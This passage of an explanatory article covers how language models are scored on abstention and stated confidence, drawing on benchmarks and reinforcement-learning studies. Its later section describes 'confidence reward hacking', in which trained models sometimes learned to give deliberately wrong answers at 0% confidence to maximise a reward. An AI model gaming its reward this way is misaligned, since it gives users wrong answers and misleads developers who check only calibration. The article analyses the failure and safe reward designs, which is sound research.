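The ARC rankings are weak evidence for this. The benchmark is easy, and 23 of the 31 models got between 95% and 98% right, so a few questions can move a model several places. Some low scores also look like failures to follow the answer format. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% right but scored 0 for its probability answers. If those answers were readable, it could score 0 only by putting 100% on a wrong option every time. GLM-4.6 got 97% right but scored only 0.48 for its probabilities, and leaving out that model alone raises the correlation for probability answers from 0.86 to about 0.91. However, elimination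 and answer-until-correct marking also reordered the models on the harder benchmarks.

Answer-until-correct marking produced some of the largest changes. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5.2 ranked 18th by accuracy but third under this marking, because it often found the right answer after a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.29, although picking options at random without repeating any would average 0.5. It probably repeated answers after being told they were wrong, or ran out of tries.

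The answer-until-correct rule also agreed best with LLM Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes for the responses they prefer. In a comparison on ARC with some of the models, its correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for accuracy. A developer could therefore use the rule to help predict a model's popularity, but users' votes do not measure whether a model can identify questions it cannot answer correctly. The repeated tries also increased the typical amount of text that a model had to read on SuperGPQA almost thirtyfold.

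### Do models obey a stated penalty?

The formula-scoring instructions given to the models stated the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT models were among those that abstained least on all three benchmarks. Answering every question is the best strategy under formula scoring, so their low abstention rates do not show that they ignored the penalty.

Cohere's model Command-R+ abstained most on every benchmark, which seems to have lowered its score. On MMLU, where questions have four options, it got 75.1% right under ordinary marking. With the same answers and no blanks, formula scoring would have given it 75.1 - 24.9/3 = 66.8%, but its actual score under formula scoring was 61.8%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 91.7%, close to its actual 92.0%. Command-R+ apparently lost about five percentage points by abstaining when it had partial knowledge, much as cautious students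 do, though some of the difference could come from the change in instructions.

On SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three, the models abstained more often and chose lower certainty levels. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have some awareness of difficulty, but the marks suggest that the models adjusted far too little. The published certainty-based scores are consistent with a scale on which the worst possible average, -6, becomes 0 and the best, 3, becomes 1. If that is the scale, only three of the 31 models averaged more than zero marks per question on SuperGPQA. A model that always chose the lowest level could not have scored below zero, since wrong answers at that level lose no marks. GPT-5 averaged about 1.1 marks and was the only model to do better than it would have by always choosing the lowest level.

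This agrees with the experiment in *Nature*, in which leading models scored below zero when an error lost 3 or 9 marks. Models do respond to a stated penalty, but some abstain too much when the deduction is small, as it is in examinations, and the tested models abstained far too little when it was large.

The failure at large penalties could mean that models misjudge their chances of being right, or that they do not act on what they can detect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found signs of the second problem in ten small models (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026). They gave the models both answerable questions and questions with no available answer, such as one about a passage that lacked the necessary information. Before each model produced its first word, they measured how strongly it favoured words that begin an answer over words that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately".

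In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this preference for answering was stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models could tell the two apart reasonably well. Yet they still leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on roughly 30% of the answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to typically about 5% of each model's internal components. The components that favoured answering generally acted earlier than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

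The researchers then trained a small separate program to read these components and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, with fewer needless abstentions. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not use. But the experiment involved no marks or penalties and did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it cannot show why larger models ignored the stated penalties in the *Nature* paper.

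### Marking the confidence itself

An examiner can ask a model for an answer and a percentage confidence, rather than rely on it to decide when to abstain. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConfidenceBench* with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that developers could not train on them. A quarter of the questions were about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

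They marked the percentages with the *Brier score*, a quadratic rule. It takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and squares it. Lower scores are better. A candidate who guesses blindly among four options and reports 25% each time can expect

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

In results published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest and therefore best score among the models, 0.103. Because of the confidence they stated, five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing blindly and admitting it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. It usually reported confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and many of its confident answers were wrong. Developers have since released newer models, so these standings are dated.

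A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right while the volunteer got 70.5%. If each had reported that overall percentage as the confidence for every answer, they would have scored 0.143 and 0.208 respectively. The volunteer therefore gained much more by telling reliable answers from doubtful ones, although this result comes from only one person. The volunteer's published results for the four types of question average 66%, not 70.5%, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.

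The questions that were meant to be unknowable also proved easier than intended. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that high-performing models stated 25% confidence on them but were right far more often than that. They interpret this as underconfidence. It could also mean that the models could infer the answers from the wording or the options, and so the questions did not test what a model does when it has no information.

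### One score for every penalty

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, built a score around how a person should use a model's confidence, which the Brier score does not specify. They start with the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which an error loses t/(1-t) marks at threshold t, and imagine a user who accepts the model's answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. They average the marks over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

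Suppose the model states confidence s. The user accepts the answer at every threshold up to s and rejects it above that. A right answer earns 1 mark at each accepted threshold, so it averages s marks. A wrong answer averages

-∫₀ˢ t/(1-t) dt = s + ln(1-s).

If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected mark is s + (1-p) ln(1-s). Its slope is 1 - (1-p)/(1-s), which is zero when s equals p. The rule is therefore proper, and overstating confidence can lose many marks.

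| Stated confidence | Mark if right | Mark if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | -0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | -1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | -3.62 |

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them older than those in ConfidenceBench. All 12 scored above zero on MedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, but below zero on SimpleQA's short factual questions, where scores ranged from -0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to -3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that reported no confidence in any SimpleQA answer would have scored higher, at 0. This suggests that good calibration in a subject a model knows well is poor evidence of how it will behave in other subjects.

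When the researchers asked for three possible answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer and its confidence, Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA rose from -2.97 to -0.25, still below zero. The accuracy of the five models they tested this way hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues also corrected the percentages afterwards. They used a separate set of questions to measure how often the model was right at each stated level, then replaced its percentages with those success rates. This raised Llama 3.3's score to 0.02. Most of this large improvement could be achieved without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3.3 got 19.4% of the questions right, and a model with that accuracy that reported 19.4% every time would also score 0.02. The other four models in this test also scored close to what a single fixed percentage would have earned. The correction removed the models' overconfidence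 but gave users little help in deciding which answers to trust.

### Training with a reward for "I don't know"

Developers can do something that examiners cannot, which is to adjust the candidate to the marking rule. Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn higher rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know", a model with probability p of being right expects p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 from answering. It should answer when this is more than r, so the answer threshold is

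t = (1+r)/2.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in this way, IBM's Granite with about 2 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen with about 4 billion. They used roughly 8,000 training questions and tested the models on about 100 others. The next table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on four-option questions from medical entrance examinations, to which the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

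| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8, 48.6, 6.6 | 65.4, 27.3, 7.3 |
| -0.5 | 25% | 49.1, 50.8, 0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0 |
| -0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4, 46.4, 7.0 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0, 6.0, 78.0 | 55.7, 27.0, 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48.0, 10.3, 41.0 |

Both models learned the rule to some extent. When the reward for abstaining was -0.5, abstaining on a four-option question never had a higher expected score than guessing, and neither model abstained. They abstained more as the reward rose.

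Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about -0.25 to 0.3, consistently reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without severely reducing accuracy. Their figures give this conclusion only limited support. At -0.25, Qwen made more errors and gave fewer right answers than before training. At 0.3, its errors and right answers both fell by 17 percentage points. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is. If a wrong answer loses 1 mark and an abstention scores 0, Qwen scores about 38% both before and after training. If a wrong answer loses 3 marks, its score rises from -16.5% to 17.1%. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

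When Granite was trained with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it stopped answering altogether. A model that always abstains earns 0.30 per question, only slightly less than the 0.32 Granite would have earned if it had behaved as it did with a reward of 0, when it answered about a fifth of the questions and got most of them right. The training method also makes such a collapse hard to reverse. It generates eight responses to each question and favours those that earn more than the average of the eight. When all eight are "I don't know", they earn the same, so nothing in the comparison encourages the model to answer.

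The opposite problem arose on competition mathematics, where the model had to write its own answers. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these questions, although the instructions allowed it. At that rate, "I don't know" would appear in only about one group of eight responses in 400, so training would include almost no examples of abstaining earning more than an error. After training with a reward of -0.25, the model still never abstained, but its errors fell from 54% to 34% because it solved more problems.

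To get round this, the researchers first trained Granite on example answers with a random 30% of the right answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. The model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, so for every 100 questions the extra training removed eight errors but also 31 right answers. The more cautious model would score higher only if each error lost almost four marks.

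The cautious model was also less accurate on the problems it attempted, getting 57% right compared with 66%. If it had learned to skip the problems it was most likely to get wrong, its accuracy on the rest should have risen. Random examples teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but don't show it when to do so. Jha and colleagues also tried the more sensible method of using "I don't know" as the training answer only where the untrained model had been wrong. On mathematics this did even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. They suggest that too many of the training examples, about 60%, were abstentions.

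A student who knows the marking rule can make a similar mistake by leaving questions blank almost at random. But a "don't know" option mostly changes which answers a student writes down, whereas training on the rule changes the model and, in these experiments, could remove knowledge it had previously used. Counting only errors would have missed this loss, since the model that always abstained made none.

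### Rewards that make a wrong answer pay

A fixed reward for abstaining also trains a model for only one threshold. To train it for all thresholds at once, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage and reward it with a proper scoring rule. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule that encourages honest percentages can still encourage wrong answers.

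Suppose the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that 0 is the best possible result. A model that is 60% sure of its answer and says so can expect

-0.6 × 0.4² - 0.4 × 0.6² = -0.24.

A model gets the highest reward, 0, by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. It is possible because the model reports its confidence in only one answer. Bickel's students had to assign a probability to every option, so they could do well only by giving the right answer a high probability.

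Adding a mark for being right can remove the incentive to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, if the confidence part of the reward is small enough. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence c earns 1 - k(1-c)² and a wrong one earns -kc². A model that honestly states its probability p of being right then earns p - kp(1-p) on average. When k is 1, this equals p², which always rises with p, so the model gains by finding better answers. When k is 2 and p is 20%, the average is 0.2 - 0.32 = -0.12, so the model would again score higher by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues show that this type of reward is safe only if k is no more than 1.

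They also trained models on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied texts. When the rewards allowed this kind of hacking, models sometimes learned to do it on some of the questions, while models trained with the safe rewards resisted it. The problem can therefore occur in practice, and a developer who checked only calibration could mistake it for success.

Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the penalties of Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds always gives a safe reward. Wu and colleagues' score is one example. The London scheme has the same structure with only two thresholds. Under the London scheme, a candidate can never gain from a deliberate error, because it earns nothing at the lowest certainty level and loses marks at the others.

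Safe rewards still differ in how heavily they punish overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under Wu and colleagues' score, claiming 80% lowers its expected mark by 0.08, while claiming 40% lowers it by 0.04. The Brier score punishes both errors equally. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily tended to state lower confidence than those trained with rewards that punished underconfidence more heavily. A developer can therefore choose whether a model is more likely to overstate or understate its confidence. For a system that gives medical advice, understating confidence will often be the safer mistake, though a user may also come to harm if it leads them to ignore a correct warning.
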